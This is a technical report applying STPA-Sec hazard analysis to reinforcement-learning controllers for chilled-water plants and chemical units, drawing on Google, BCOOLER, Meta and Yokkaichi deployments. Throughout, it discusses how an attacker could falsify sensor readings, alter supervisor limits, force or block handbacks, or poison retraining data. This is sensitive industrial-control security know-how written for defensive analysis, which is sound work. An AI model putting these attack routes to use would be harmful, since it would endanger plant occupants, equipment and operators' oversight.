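# Security analysis of reinforcement-learning process controllers supervised by rule-based safety layers

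## Learned setpoint controllers and the layers that supervise them

Large cooling systems and chemical units run on target values, such as a water temperature of 7 °C, a fixed liquid level in a column or a steady duct pressure. Engineers have traditionally written the rules that set these targets, but some operators now leave part of the choice to a learned policy, a controller trained by reinforcement learning to choose targets that save energy. The policy reads the plant's measurements and proposes new targets every few minutes. Conventional rules check the proposals, and a person can switch the policy off. A security analysis of this arrangement examines what someone could cause by interfering with the measurements, the rules or the person.

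### A chilled-water plant and its setpoints

A chilled-water plant cools a large building or a campus by pumping cold water through coils. Fans blow indoor air across the coils, which cools and dries the air and warms the water. In cold weather, outside air can remove most of the heat from the returning water. Otherwise the plant needs a chiller, which works like a refrigerator and moves the heat into a separate loop of condenser water. That loop runs to an outdoor cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away. Larger plants have several chillers, towers and pumps, both for capacity and as spares.

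A setpoint is the target value that a local control loop tries to reach. For example, if the setpoint for water leaving a chiller is 7 °C and a sensor reads 7.6 °C, a small dedicated controller increases the chiller's cooling until the gap closes. Most such loops use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which computes the correction from the present error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing. A higher level of the control system chooses the setpoint, and the loop does not check whether that choice is sensible.

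In a conventional plant, a rule-based controller above the local loops turns equipment on and off and issues setpoints according to experience and basic physics. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons such rules waste energy: the number of possible setpoint combinations is enormous, the best one shifts with weather and load, and the equipment changes as it ages. A learned policy takes over this upper level, usually leaving the local loops as they were.

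### Trial, reward and constraint

Reinforcement learning finds a control strategy by trial and reward. At each step $t$ the policy receives the state of the plant $s_t$, a list of measurements such as temperatures and flow rates. It responds with an action $a_t$, here a list of setpoints, and then receives a reward $r_t$. For a cooling plant the natural reward is the energy used during the step with a minus sign in front. The policy aims at the total over many steps because actions have delayed effects: cooling a building ahead of the midday heat costs energy now and may save more later. Luo and colleagues, who tested a learned policy on two real plants, write the problem as

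$$\max_{\pi}\; E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad x \le a_t \le y,\qquad c_s(s_t,\dots,s_{T_c}) \le u .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The lowest and highest permitted setpoints are $x$ and $y$. The function $c_s$ summarises the plant's readings over the next period, for instance as the highest water temperature, and $u$ is the upper limit on $c_s$.

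The policy can always keep $a_t$ between $x$ and $y$ because it chooses $a_t$, but the condition on $c_s$ concerns future readings. Luo and colleagues found that condition impossible to guarantee, and had their policy discard any action that its own model predicted would break the limit. The filter's reliability therefore depends on the accuracy of the model and of the readings it uses.

Another way to handle a limit is to put it into the reward. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did this for the units that blow cold air into server rooms:

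$$r = r_0-\beta_1\sum_m f_m^3-\beta_2\sum_n \ln\!\big(1+e^{T_n-\rho_T}\big)-\beta_3\sum_m o_m-\beta_4\sum_m \ln\!\big(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\big).$$

The fan speed $f_m$ of unit $m$ is cubed because fan power grows with the cube of speed, and $o_m$ is the opening of the unit's water valve. $T_n$ is a temperature in a cold aisle, the corridor from which servers draw their air, and $L_m$ is the temperature of the air leaving unit $m$. The $\rho$ values are thresholds, the $\beta$ values are weights, and $r_0$ is a constant that keeps the reward positive. The logarithms are soft penalties. Before weighting, each is about 0.007 when the reading is five units below its threshold, 0.69 at the threshold, and 5.007 five units above.

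This policy's measure of thermal safety is a sum over sensor readings. A sensor that reads low in the training data makes the penalty for a warm aisle too small, and one that reads low in operation gives the policy an incorrect state.

Trial and error on a live plant would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so training mostly happens elsewhere. Some developers build a simulator. Zhan and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from the plant's historical logs. Those logs cover a narrow range of states because they come from conventional controllers, which stay within familiar conditions. Outside that range the learned estimates can be too optimistic, and Zhan and colleagues designed much of their method to limit this problem. The problem also matters for security, because anyone who can alter a reading can move the policy into states the logs never covered.

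### The supervisor, the switch and the safety system

A rule-based supervisor normally sits between the policy and the equipment and accepts, changes or rejects each proposed setpoint. Its rules come in two forms. A range limit is a fixed bound on the setpoint, which the supervisor can check without a sensor. The simulator in *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026), a competition to control simulated buildings, uses range limits to prevent a policy from saving energy by shutting off the air. At most 70 percent of the air may recirculate, and dampers must stay at least 10 percent open. A measured limit is a bound on a condition of the plant, such as the actual temperature of the water leaving it, and the supervisor needs a sensor to check it.

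The supervisor can also hand control back to the rule-based controller automatically when a limit check fails. In an operator override, a person rejects the policy's setpoints or forces a handback. Luo and colleagues describe a building management system modified to switch safely between its own rules and an outside agent's recommendations. Safety checks in that system could also alter an action before it reached the equipment.

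Hazardous processes have one more layer, the safety instrumented system, whose only function is to bring the process to a safe state when a dangerous condition appears. It has its own sensors, logic, and valves or breakers, and should not depend on the control system it protects against.

### Google's 2018 system

The first well-known controller of this general type controlled cooling in Google's data centers. Google and DeepMind had built a recommendation system in 2016, but operators reported that carrying out its recommendations by hand took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which acted directly. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud took a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future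 energy use, and the program chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that met a set of safety constraints. It then sent the commands back to the site.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Two of them act on a command before it takes effect. The cloud program estimated its own uncertainty and discarded low-confidence actions. In two-layer verification, it then checked each action against operator-defined constraints, and the local control system, acting as supervisor, checked the action again against its own constraints. During operation, Google monitored the system continuously for violations and kept the cloud and the site in constant communication. A violation triggered an automatic failover to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to avoid abrupt changes in the plant. The old rules and heuristics served as a backup, and a human could override any AI action.

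The savings in energy per unit of cooling grew from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent nine months later. Gamble and Gao measured this against the sites' past performance rather than against the old controller running in the same weather, so the figure is weaker evidence than a side-by-side test would give. They also gave up some savings for safety by holding the system to a narrow operating range.

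The later papers with Google co-authors deal with other people's buildings. Luo and colleagues, a team from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, applied the approach to commercial cooling plants in 2022. Goldfeder and colleagues, two of them at Google, are running a competition until January 2027. Entrants train on six simulated buildings, and the organisers score them on six unseen ones. Live trials at four partner sites are to follow, in which participants never control physical equipment directly. The organisers are holding the contest because controllers tend to work only in the building they were developed for, and they write that broad real-world adoption of optimised control "remains elusive".

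### Where learned controllers run in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent case is from Zhan and colleagues, whose policy ran for more than 2,000 hours between January and December 2024 in two server rooms of a large commercial data center in China. The operator let the policy control four cooling units per room at first, then six, then all ten or eleven, while PID loops ran any remaining units. They report that the policy cut the energy use of the server-room air units by 14 to 21 percent, excluding the chillers that supply them, and never breached the 25 °C cold-aisle limit. In the larger room, the air units drew about 37 kW under PID control and about 30 kW under the policy, with a server load of roughly 620 kW.

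The controller in this case has little supervision. A policy server inside the data center computes fan speeds and valve openings every five minutes, smooths each by averaging it with the previous four outputs, and writes the result directly to the units over Modbus, an industrial communication protocol. The software also filters out problematic sensor data. The description of the deployed architecture includes no rule-based check between the policy server and the units. The outputs are not setpoints in the strict sense, because the policy controls the valves directly and no temperature loop corrects it.

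Meta's case is larger but less fully documented. The company began using AI to set supply airflow in 2021, according to its article *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), which reports average reductions of 20 percent in fan energy and 4 percent in water use in one pilot region. Meta has since extended the method to the air-cooled data centers in its fleet, according to its *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026). The 2026 article repeats the pilot's percentages, so they don't show how much the whole fleet saves.

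The longest-running example in the chemical industry is at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Neither PID loops nor more advanced conventional control had worked on one of its distillation columns, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as they could. The automation company Yokogawa trained a policy on a simulator of the column. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports that operators then spent six months reviewing the policy's proposals and typing the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. Direct control began with a 35-day run in January and February 2022. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted the controller after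 almost a year of testing. Control Global reports that it has now run for more than four years without model-related problems. Steam use fell by about 40 percent compared with manual control.

At Yokkaichi, rule-based limits bound what the policy can do, the existing alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can stop the policy and return to conventional control. An ENEOS manager told Control Global that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say they were not worried because the site has safety instrumentation and they could simply stop the AI. One of them also recalls that during the first 35 days several operators phoned to ask whether it was OK to stop it, because it was using the valves in ways they had not thought of. Some operators evidently did not feel entirely free to stop it themselves. All of these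 accounts come from the vendor, its customer or a publication the vendor paid, which is a reason to discount the safety record somewhat.

Building-management companies are also introducing AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) covers Honeywell's Forge Cognition, which customers can run in manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode and operators can override at any time. Honeywell is piloting it at sites that include a Dubai hotel and a Singapore mall. Climate Control News' *Willow live in 47 countries* (2026) describes agents from the software company Willow that adjust equipment within limits the customer can set and edit, with approval thresholds, human override, rollback and an audit trail. Neither article explains how the agents choose their actions, so these products may not use reinforcement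 learning. They are relevant because they have the same structure, in which rules limit software that proposes or takes actions and a person can override it.

None of this makes learned setpoint control common practice. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, coded 28 control studies and found that 18 had tested their method only in simulation, while five had reached physical hardware or a production site. One person coded each paper from its abstract, so the counts are approximate. The savings are also hard to compare. In *AI cooling optimization* (2026), Uptime Institute warns that reported figures may be of little help in predicting results at another site, and notes that the industry still cites Google's 2016 claim of savings of up to 40 percent.

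### Reinforcement learning or predictive control

Whether Google's 2018 system counts as reinforcement learning is disputed. Gamble and Gao never use the term. They describe networks that predict the consequences of candidate actions and a search for the action that uses the least energy within the constraints. This description also fits model predictive control, in which a controller uses a model to forecast the plant over some horizon, computes the best commands, applies the first and starts again with fresh readings. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, does not count Google's data-center cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning until a public primary source establishes it.

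However, Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, call their own algorithm reinforcement learning and describe it as similar to the one that cooled Google's data centers. Similar algorithms could still differ on this point, but the team was in a position to know, and the evidence leans toward the data-center algorithm being reinforcement learning too.

Some of the confusion probably arises because Google had two systems, and a label that fits one may not fit the other. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) classifies Google's work as predictive control and cites a 17.9 percent cost reduction that Nevena Lazic and colleagues reported in 2018. Zhan and colleagues list that work among methods that control air on the server floor. The operator whom Gamble and Gao quote, however, describes the AI producing colder water, which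 happens on the water side of the cooling system.

Reinforcement learning and predictive control differ little here. A reinforcement learner of this type trains a network to estimate the long-run result of an action, while a predictive controller uses a model of how the plant will respond. Luo and colleagues trained their network to predict average power over a fixed window ahead. The controller uses that prediction the same way whether it is called a value estimate or a rough forecast.

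The choice of label matters little for security. Both kinds of controller read the plant through sensors, choose the action that appears best given those readings, and send it to a local layer that may check it. A false reading misleads both. One difference is that a predictive controller with an explicit physical model gives engineers a forecast to compare with a suspicious sensor, unlike a network that only scores actions. If a policy retrains on plant data, as the one by Luo and colleagues did every day, a false reading can keep affecting it after the sensor is correct again. A predictive controller that keeps refitting its model to plant data has the same weakness.

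### When the inputs or the checks are false

Zhan and colleagues saw no thermal violations in 2,000 hours, and the Yokkaichi column has run for years. These deployments are evidence that a learned policy can behave well when its sensors are accurate and the layers around it are intact, but they are not evidence about a plant where someone has tampered with either.

Google's eight mechanisms guard mainly against bad commands computed from good data and against lost connections. Uncertainty estimates might flag a wildly unusual reading, but they are much less useful when a reading is wrong but plausible. Checking a command twice also adds little protection if both checks use the same sensor. If chilled water at 10 °C is misread as 7 °C, the policy has no signal to cool harder, a limit on the measured temperature is not triggered, and the operator's screen looks normal. Range limits on setpoints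 still hold because they don't depend on a sensor, but a setpoint can be within its permitted range and still be wrong for the conditions.

The supervisor can fail even if the policy is working perfectly. It is software with stored limits and a switching rule, and anyone who can change those can widen a bound, block a handback or force one at a bad moment.

A security analysis of this kind of plant considers what happens when the policy's inputs, or the layer that checks the policy, cannot be trusted. STPA-Sec, a method that treats both accidents and attacks as failures of control, examines this step by step, starting with the losses the plant's owner considers unacceptable.

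## Choosing the losses, the hazards and the boundary of the analysis

STPA-Sec is the security version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety method that grew out of Nancy Leveson's work at MIT. In the first step, the analyst decides which losses to consider, which plant states could lead to them, and how much of the plant's surroundings the analysis has to include.

### Accidents without a broken part

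STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP, in which an accident happens when the controls on a system do not keep its behaviour within safe limits. These controls include automatic loops and interlocks, but also procedures, managers and regulators. Many other safety methods look for a chain of failures, such as a pump seizing, an alarm not sounding and an operator reacting too late. In STAMP, an accident can happen without any component failing. For example, a policy may choose a water temperature that suited last week's weather, a supervisor may accept it because it is within the range limit, and the chiller may reach it exactly while the building overheats.

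The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides STPA into four steps. Analysts first define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what and with which feedback. Third, they identify the circumstances in which each command would be unsafe. Finally, they work out how each unsafe command could arise, or how a safe command could fail to take effect.

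Khan (2019), in *Identification and Mitigation of Cyber Vulnerabilities in Industrial Control Systems*, applies the four steps to a fire sprinkler. The loss is a building on fire, and the hazard is a fire that the system does not suppress in time. A controller detects smoke and starts the sprinkler. The start command is unsafe if it comes late, which could happen if someone is feeding the controller false readings. Khan's remedy is a fire extinguisher, which works without the controller, and a management rule that maintenance staff must look after the extinguisher.

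The false readings make this a security example. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, proposed STPA-Sec, which keeps the steps of STPA and adds deliberate causes to the last step. They wanted security analysts to concentrate less on threats and more on the structure that lets a system enter a vulnerable state. Starting with the losses is practical because an owner can usually name the few that matter but can only guess who might cause them. Khan goes further and begins by assuming that an attacker is already inside the system.

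### Losses and hazards of the example plant

The handbook defines a loss as harm to anything stakeholders value, if they find that harm unacceptable. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions outside the system. Engineers can control hazards, but they often cannot control whether a hazard leads to a loss. For example, warm supply water is a hazard, but whether servers then fail also depends on the outdoor temperature and the servers' workload.

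The worked example is a chilled-water plant modelled on the two that Luo and colleagues controlled. One of those cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The example plant serves a campus with a clinic, plus a server room, which is an addition to the published sites. As in the trial, its policy reads 50 measurements every five minutes and proposes 12 settings, some of them setpoints and some commands to switch equipment on or off. The owner wants to prevent four losses:

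- L-1: injury or illness among patients, occupants or staff
- L-2: damage to chillers, pumps or cooling towers
- L-3: loss of computing service in the server room
- L-4: loss of trust in the plant, so that staff no longer rely on its readings, its limits or the policy

The example's list of losses excludes wasted energy, and the handbook advises analysts to record such exclusions. Luo and colleagues measured energy savings of about 9 and 13 percent at their two sites, and someone could wipe out savings of that size without harming anyone or anything. An owner who cares about that would need to add a fifth loss.

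| Hazard | Losses | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: Supply water stays above 45 °F (7.2 °C) for longer than the most sensitive load tolerates | L-1, L-3 | Supply water must not stay above 45 °F for longer than that load tolerates |
| H-2: Water in the chilled-water loop reaches its freezing point, 32 °F (0 °C) | L-2, L-3 | Water everywhere in the loop must stay above 32 °F |
| H-3: The plant runs with water flow or refrigerant pressure outside the equipment's limits | L-1, L-2, L-3 | Flow and pressure must stay within the equipment's limits whenever the plant runs |
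| H-4: Recorded temperatures or flows differ from the true ones by more than the sensors' rated error | L-4 | Records must match the true state of the plant within that error |

The duration in H-1 has to come from the people who run the loads. If a lecture hall can go without cold water for two hours but the server room for only fifteen minutes, the duration for the plant is fifteen minutes, during which the policy makes three decisions. The 45 °F limit is specific to this example, and another plant would have its own.

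Inverting each hazard gives a constraint, but H-1 needs a further one for when prevention fails, because Luo and colleagues found that no policy can guarantee that future readings will stay within a limit. If supply water rises above 45 °F, the plant must detect this and restore cooling, or reduce the load, before the tolerated time runs out. The constraint does not specify which device detects the rise, because the handbook warns against choosing solutions this early.

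A stuck valve or a failed sensor does not belong in the table because it is a cause that the fourth step should find. H-4 comes close to breaking this rule, since a false record is only one possible cause of warm or frozen water in the first three losses. It still counts as a hazard because of L-4, since staff who discover that the plant's records were false may stop trusting the plant even if nothing overheated.

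### How the list changes for a chemical unit

In a chemical unit, the material in the process can hurt people. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* analyses a reactor that uses a toxic catalyst. The losses are deaths from exposure and economic loss, and the hazards are a toxic release and an inability to make the product. The people at risk from a chemical unit may live outside the site, and the owner can hardly leave environmental damage out of the losses. In the reactor studied in *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020), an overflow could kill two or more people and a runaway reaction ten or more.

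Stopping a chilled-water plant starts hazard H-1, whereas stopping a chemical unit usually interrupts production but makes people safer, provided that cooling and venting keep working. A safety system for a chemical unit can therefore use shutdown as its safe state.

The upper and lower limits on a temperature may also protect different things. Altawairqi and Maarek (2019), in *Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA*, set limits of 1,500 and 2,000 °C for a steel furnace. Below the lower limit the furnace cannot make steel, and above the upper limit it threatens people as well as production. They also list "Furnace is physically injuring people" as a hazard, but it is a loss under the handbook's definition. The mistake matters because a plant can only prevent an injury by acting on a state that comes before it.

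### What belongs inside the boundary

According to the handbook, the most useful boundary includes the parts that the system's designers have some control over. In an ordinary plant, these might be the machines, the control system and the staff. With a learned policy, much of what determines a setpoint happens outside these parts.

The link to the cloud is the most obvious thing a narrow boundary can leave out. If the policy runs off site and the analysis begins where its setpoints arrive, a setpoint computed from an old snapshot of the plant looks the same as a fresh one. The analysis would also miss that anyone able to cut the link could choose when a handback happens.

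The vendor can change the policy without anyone at the plant touching it. In the trial by Luo and colleagues, DeepMind and Google supplied the policy, while Trane supplied the building management system and the rule-based controller. If the boundary excludes the vendors, a faulty or malicious update will appear only as odd behaviour by the policy, and the analysis will include no constraints specifying who must approve updates or how the plant can return to the previous version.

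Daily retraining, which the same trial used, carries false readings into later decisions. At one record every five minutes, a day of false readings adds 288 records to the training set, about 3 percent of a month's data, and they stay there after someone repairs the sensor. An analysis that covers only live readings would miss their effect on decisions after the repair.

An analysis can easily leave out the engineer who writes the limits. Luo and colleagues kept the permitted actions, the objective and the constraints in a configuration for each facility, including 24 constraints on the plant's readings. If the analysis takes these numbers as given, it cannot detect that a limit of 54 °F should have been 45 °F, whether someone entered it by mistake or changed it deliberately. If the same engineer also gives the supervisor the wrong number, both layers will accept water that is too warm.

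The boundary of the analysis should include what the owner controls, including what the plant does when the link fails and what the vendor's contract requires. The weather, the electricity grid and the inside of the cloud provider's data center are outside it because the owner doesn't control them.

### MIT's study of a chiller plant

The nearest published baseline is Khan and Madnick's *Cybersafety Analysis of Industrial Control Systems* (2020), which applies their refinement of STPA-Sec to a facility that supplies electricity, steam and chilled water to its buildings. The facility's six steam-driven and eight electric chillers can together remove about 120 MW of heat.

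They chose damage to critical equipment and inability to provide chilled water as their two losses. Their hazards are operation outside normal limits of temperature, pressure, load or flow, steps in the wrong order, and steps at the wrong time. Neither loss covers injury, so L-1 and L-4 of the example plant have no counterpart. Their control structure is broad, however. It runs from regulators and company leadership down through engineers and operators to the individual chiller, and it includes the IT department and outside contractors.

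From this picture Khan and Madnick picked one loop, in which a chiller's controller adjusts the speed of its compressor. They listed ten unsafe cases for the command to increase speed and worked out loss scenarios for one of them. In that case, the compressor stays at a speed that makes it resonate, which damages its bearings and shaft. The motor's drive normally skips such speeds, but at this plant it accepted changes to the list of skipped speeds over the network. An attacker could also falsify the control-room screen, so an operator who relied only on it might not notice. Khan and Madnick trace the weakness to management's decision to allow that type of drive.

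Their recommendations apply to the same range of people. The drive must not accept such changes over the network. Contractors must show that they follow the company's security policy before they enter, and a hardware device must make the off-site monitoring link one-way. Operators need training, a printed list of the dangerous speeds and a second reading of compressor speed that does not pass through the control system. If the two readings disagree, the operators must shut down the compressor.

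Khan and Madnick tested none of the scenarios on equipment. One of the ten unsafe cases also seems to have its direction reversed, because it lists a failure to speed up when the water is already colder than its setpoint. The study is most useful for its wide control structure and for the second, independent reading, which would also protect a plant with a learned policy.

The facility has no learned controller. The closest thing is a contracted energy management service, which applies predictive analytics to plant data, weather and prices to recommend efficient operating points. Khan and Madnick make the service responsible for keeping its recommendations within the generator's capability, but they do not work through a case in which a recommendation is wrong.

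Their literature search found no detailed published application of STPA-Sec to industrial control systems. RL-STPA adapts the safety method, STPA, to learned policies, but there still appears to be no published STPA-Sec analysis of a reinforcement-learning plant controller under a rule-based supervisor. The analysis of the example plant therefore can't be checked against a finished analysis of the same kind.

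### When another method serves better

Many chemical sites already have a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team goes through the plant's drawings section by section and considers what would follow from too much flow, too little pressure and similar deviations. Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) then takes the serious cases and puts numbers on them. For the reactor overflow that Tantawy and colleagues studied, the existing protection leaves an expected $1.13\times10^{-4}$ overflows a year, and the tolerable figure is $10^{-6}$. A new safety system must therefore reduce the risk by a factor of

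$$\frac{1.13\times10^{-4}}{10^{-6}}=113,$$

which means it may fail at most once in 113 demands.

The calculation multiplies the failure probabilities of the layers, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. Tantawy and colleagues note that control and safety systems often exchange data, so an attacker who compromises the control system may be able to reach the safety system through it. Their extension, CLOPA, includes the probabilities of such attacks. If a direct attack on the safety system has a 0.3 percent chance of succeeding, and an attacker has a 4.3 percent chance of reaching it from a compromised control system, the required factor rises from 113 to about 500. If the chance of a successful direct attack exceeds about 0.7 percent, no safety system can meet the target, however reliable its hardware.

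The weak point is the attack probabilities. Tantawy and colleagues took theirs from their own penetration tests and a public vulnerability database, and they acknowledge that no agreed data exist. The result is also sensitive to these probabilities. Near the limit, changing the direct-attack probability by a tenth of a percentage point can change the required factor by around 80 percent. LOPA is the better tool for deciding how reliable a safety system must be when good failure data exist, and CLOPA is useful for finding out how secure that system must be before its reliability matters much. Neither fits the example plant well, because the plant has no separate safety system, and a policy and a supervisor that read the same sensor are not independent layers whose probabilities can simply be multiplied.

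*Outage and asset damage triggered by malicious manipulation of the control system* (Iaiani, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2021) describes POROS, a method for analysing remote manipulation of equipment, as a reverse HAZOP. Analysts start from a damaging event and work back to the valves and motors that an attacker would have to operate through the control system to cause it. The method assumes that the attacker has already passed the network's defences and can give any instruction. On an offshore gas compression platform, 7 of the 12 damaging combinations required manipulating only one component.

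Mechanical protection, such as a pressure relief valve, keeps working in these cases because nobody can operate it remotely. The platform had no such protection against some other combinations, including overfilling a vessel. POROS is therefore the better choice when the owner wants to know where to add mechanical protection. It is less useful for falsified inputs, where the attacker gives no instruction and the policy produces the harmful setpoint.

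A chemical site can combine the methods by taking its hazards from an existing HAZOP and using STPA-Sec to analyse the vendors, operators and software that the plant's drawings leave out.

### Who the attacker is

Altawairqi and Maarek object that STPA-Sec does not separate deliberate scenarios from accidental ones or capture an attacker's goals or capabilities. This can leave an owner with a long list of scenarios and no basis for deciding which to address first.

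They combine the control structure with an attack-defence tree. The attacker's goal is at the top, the parts of the control loop that the attacker could interfere with are below it, and the weaknesses of particular components are at the bottom. Defences are attached at points throughout the tree. A profile of the attacker's skills then limits the analysis to the branches that the attacker could follow. They illustrate the method with the attack on a German steel mill reported in 2014, but they do not show that the trees lead to better decisions than STPA-Sec alone.

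STPA-SafeSec, an extension from 2016, instead adds a layer of physical components beneath the control structure and includes losses of integrity and availability among the possible causes. Shin, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Application of STPA-SafeSec for a cyber-attack impact analysis of NPPs*, tried it on a test-bed that simulates the condensate water system of a nuclear power plant. They mapped the control loop for a tank's water level onto the actual controller, sensor, pump, valve and network switch, and identified eleven hazardous control actions that could lead to an emergency shutdown. They compared STPA-SafeSec with four other methods and rated it as the only one that covers how safety and security affect each other, but also as not user-friendly.

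The component layer shows where someone could interfere, which helps analysts decide what to test first. It answers only part of the objection, because it does not describe who would interfere. *SAFE and Secure* comes closer by building an established adversary model into a hazard analysis, which lets analysts describe the immediate effect on a component separately from its cause.

Shin and colleagues also leave out breaches of confidentiality, because leaked information does not directly disturb the process. That is reasonable for a leaked tank level but less so for a learned policy's logs, which an attacker could use to learn which readings change the policy's setpoints.

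The objection does not change the losses and hazards of the example plant, because supply water at 50 °F is just as harmful whoever caused it. It does matter for particular scenarios, so each scenario for the plant has to state which readings, limits or commands a person would need to be able to change, and from where. The owner can check this access but can mostly only guess at an attacker's motives.

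## Drawing the policy, the supervisor and the operator as nested controllers

An analyst needs a map of the readings, limits and commands to say which of them a person would have to change. The second step of STPA-Sec produces this map, called the control structure. The example plant's control structure follows the trial by Luo and colleagues, who published their policy's algorithm, many of its limits and the rules for switching it on and off.

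### What a control structure contains

In the diagrams of the *STPA Handbook*, arrows pointing down are commands and arrows pointing up are feedback, so a controller's height in the diagram shows its authority. Every controller has a process model and a control algorithm. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes the process model as beliefs formed from feedback and other information, and the control algorithm as whatever chooses a command given those beliefs. A human operator's process model is a mental picture of the plant, and the control algorithm is the operating procedures.

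An arrow means only that information can pass between two boxes. A command may have no effect and a reading may be wrong. In the handbook's words, "a control structure does not assume obedience". This suits a security analysis because the analyst can take each arrow in turn and consider what happens if someone blocks, delays or changes the information it carries.

A controller's responsibilities determine which arrows it needs. Suppose the example plant's supervisor must return control to the rule-based controller once supply water has been above 45 °F for five minutes, which leaves ten of the fifteen minutes that the server room tolerates. The supervisor then needs the water temperature, the time the water has been too warm, and a signal showing whether the rule-based controller is ready to take over. A designer could easily forget the readiness signal, and the supervisor might then hand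 the plant to a program that has stopped.

### The BCOOLER trial

Luo and colleagues ran their controller, BCOOLER, for three months at each of two sites. It alternated daily with Trane's rule-based controller, so both met roughly the same weather and the same mix of weekdays. The team dropped the two hours of data after each changeover, when the plant might still be responding to the previous controller, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. In this comparison, the savings were 9 percent at the university and 13 percent at the other site. Preparations for the trial included tuning the rules, so the savings at an average plant would probably be larger.

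The trial covered less than a full year, and the savings shrank when it was hot and the load was high. Luo and colleagues suggest that the equipment then runs close to capacity, which leaves the policy few options. The plant would probably also recover most slowly from a wrong setpoint during those hours.

Three months of daily changeovers come to about 90 at each site, roughly half of them handbacks to the rules. That is good evidence that planned handbacks work, but weaker evidence about handbacks that happen during a fault or that someone has provoked.

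The team selected 50 of the 176 available measurements for the policy. The policy had to stay within 59 limits on its 12 settings and the 24 limits on the plant's readings, and it had about a minute to compute each decision.

Luo and colleagues write that some violation of the 24 limits on readings was acceptable if it was small. The policy kept within the limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. A supervisor for such a plant therefore needs a tolerance as well as a limit, and somebody can change either one.

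### From 50 readings to 12 settings

For each decision, the program generates about 100,000 candidate combinations of settings. It fills in one setting at a time, drawing most values close to the current ones and a few further away, and drops values that break a limit. A coarse grid with four values for each continuous setting would give about ten million combinations.

Ten neural networks then score every candidate. They share one design but started from different random weights and received the training data in a different order. Each network takes the 50 readings and the 12 settings and makes 25 predictions: the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 limited readings will reach. For every prediction the program computes the mean $\mu$ of the ten answers and their standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how much the networks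 disagree. A candidate $a$ survives an upper limit $u$ only if

$$\mu_c(a)+\alpha\,\sigma_c(a)\le u ,$$

where $c$ is the limited reading and $\alpha$ sets the size of the safety margin.

The trial used $\alpha=1$. If the supply-water limit $u$ is 45 °F, a candidate with a predicted peak of 44.6 °F and a standard deviation of 0.3 °F scores 44.9 °F, so the program keeps it. A candidate with a predicted peak of 44.8 °F and the same standard deviation scores 45.1 °F, so the program drops it even though the predicted peak is below the limit. If the networks had agreed more closely on that second candidate, with a standard deviation of 0.1 °F, it would have scored 44.9 °F and the program would have kept it.

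The program normally picks the surviving candidate with the lowest $\mu_E+\alpha\sigma_E$, where $E$ is energy use, so uncertainty counts against a candidate. In 5 percent of decisions it explores instead, to give the networks new data to learn from. Uncertainty then counts in a candidate's favour, and the program draws one of the survivors at random, with better scores more likely. Exploration affects about 14 of the 288 decisions a day, and an operator who notices an odd setpoint cannot tell whether it came from exploration or from a false reading unless the screen marks it.

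If no candidate survives, the policy gives control back to the rules.

The safety margin accounts only for disagreement between the ten networks. They all receive the same readings, so if a sensor reads 2 °F low, they can agree closely on a wrong prediction.

Luo and colleagues used rules based on engineering knowledge and past data for one of the 12 settings, the number of running chillers, and left the rest to the networks. They did this because a chiller must not switch on or off more than once every two hours, and the networks look only 15 minutes ahead. The analyst should draw these rules above the learned part in the policy's box, because they also depend on readings. A cooling load reading that is too low could leave the plant one chiller short for up to two hours.

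Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL-STPA* that a network that maps observations directly to actions has no internal parts for an analyst to draw in a control structure. They replace the control structure with subtasks, which for a delivery drone are take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They then test the policy on each subtask with noisy sensors, delayed actuators and wind.

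BCOOLER is easier to draw because its networks only predict, while ordinary code does the sampling, filtering and choosing. An analyst can check whether the filter has the right limits without understanding the networks, and can test the predictions separately. The approach of Senczyszyn and colleagues is a better starting point for a plant whose network outputs setpoints directly. A chiller plant has no take-off or landing to use as subtasks, but its operating modes could serve instead, since cooling with chillers and cooling with outside air involve different settings and limits.

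### Range limits and measured limits

The 59 limits on settings are range limits, and the 24 on readings are measured limits. At one of the two sites, the policy could set a chiller's water temperature from 40 to 52 °F and the condenser water flow from 700 to 5,400 gallons a minute.

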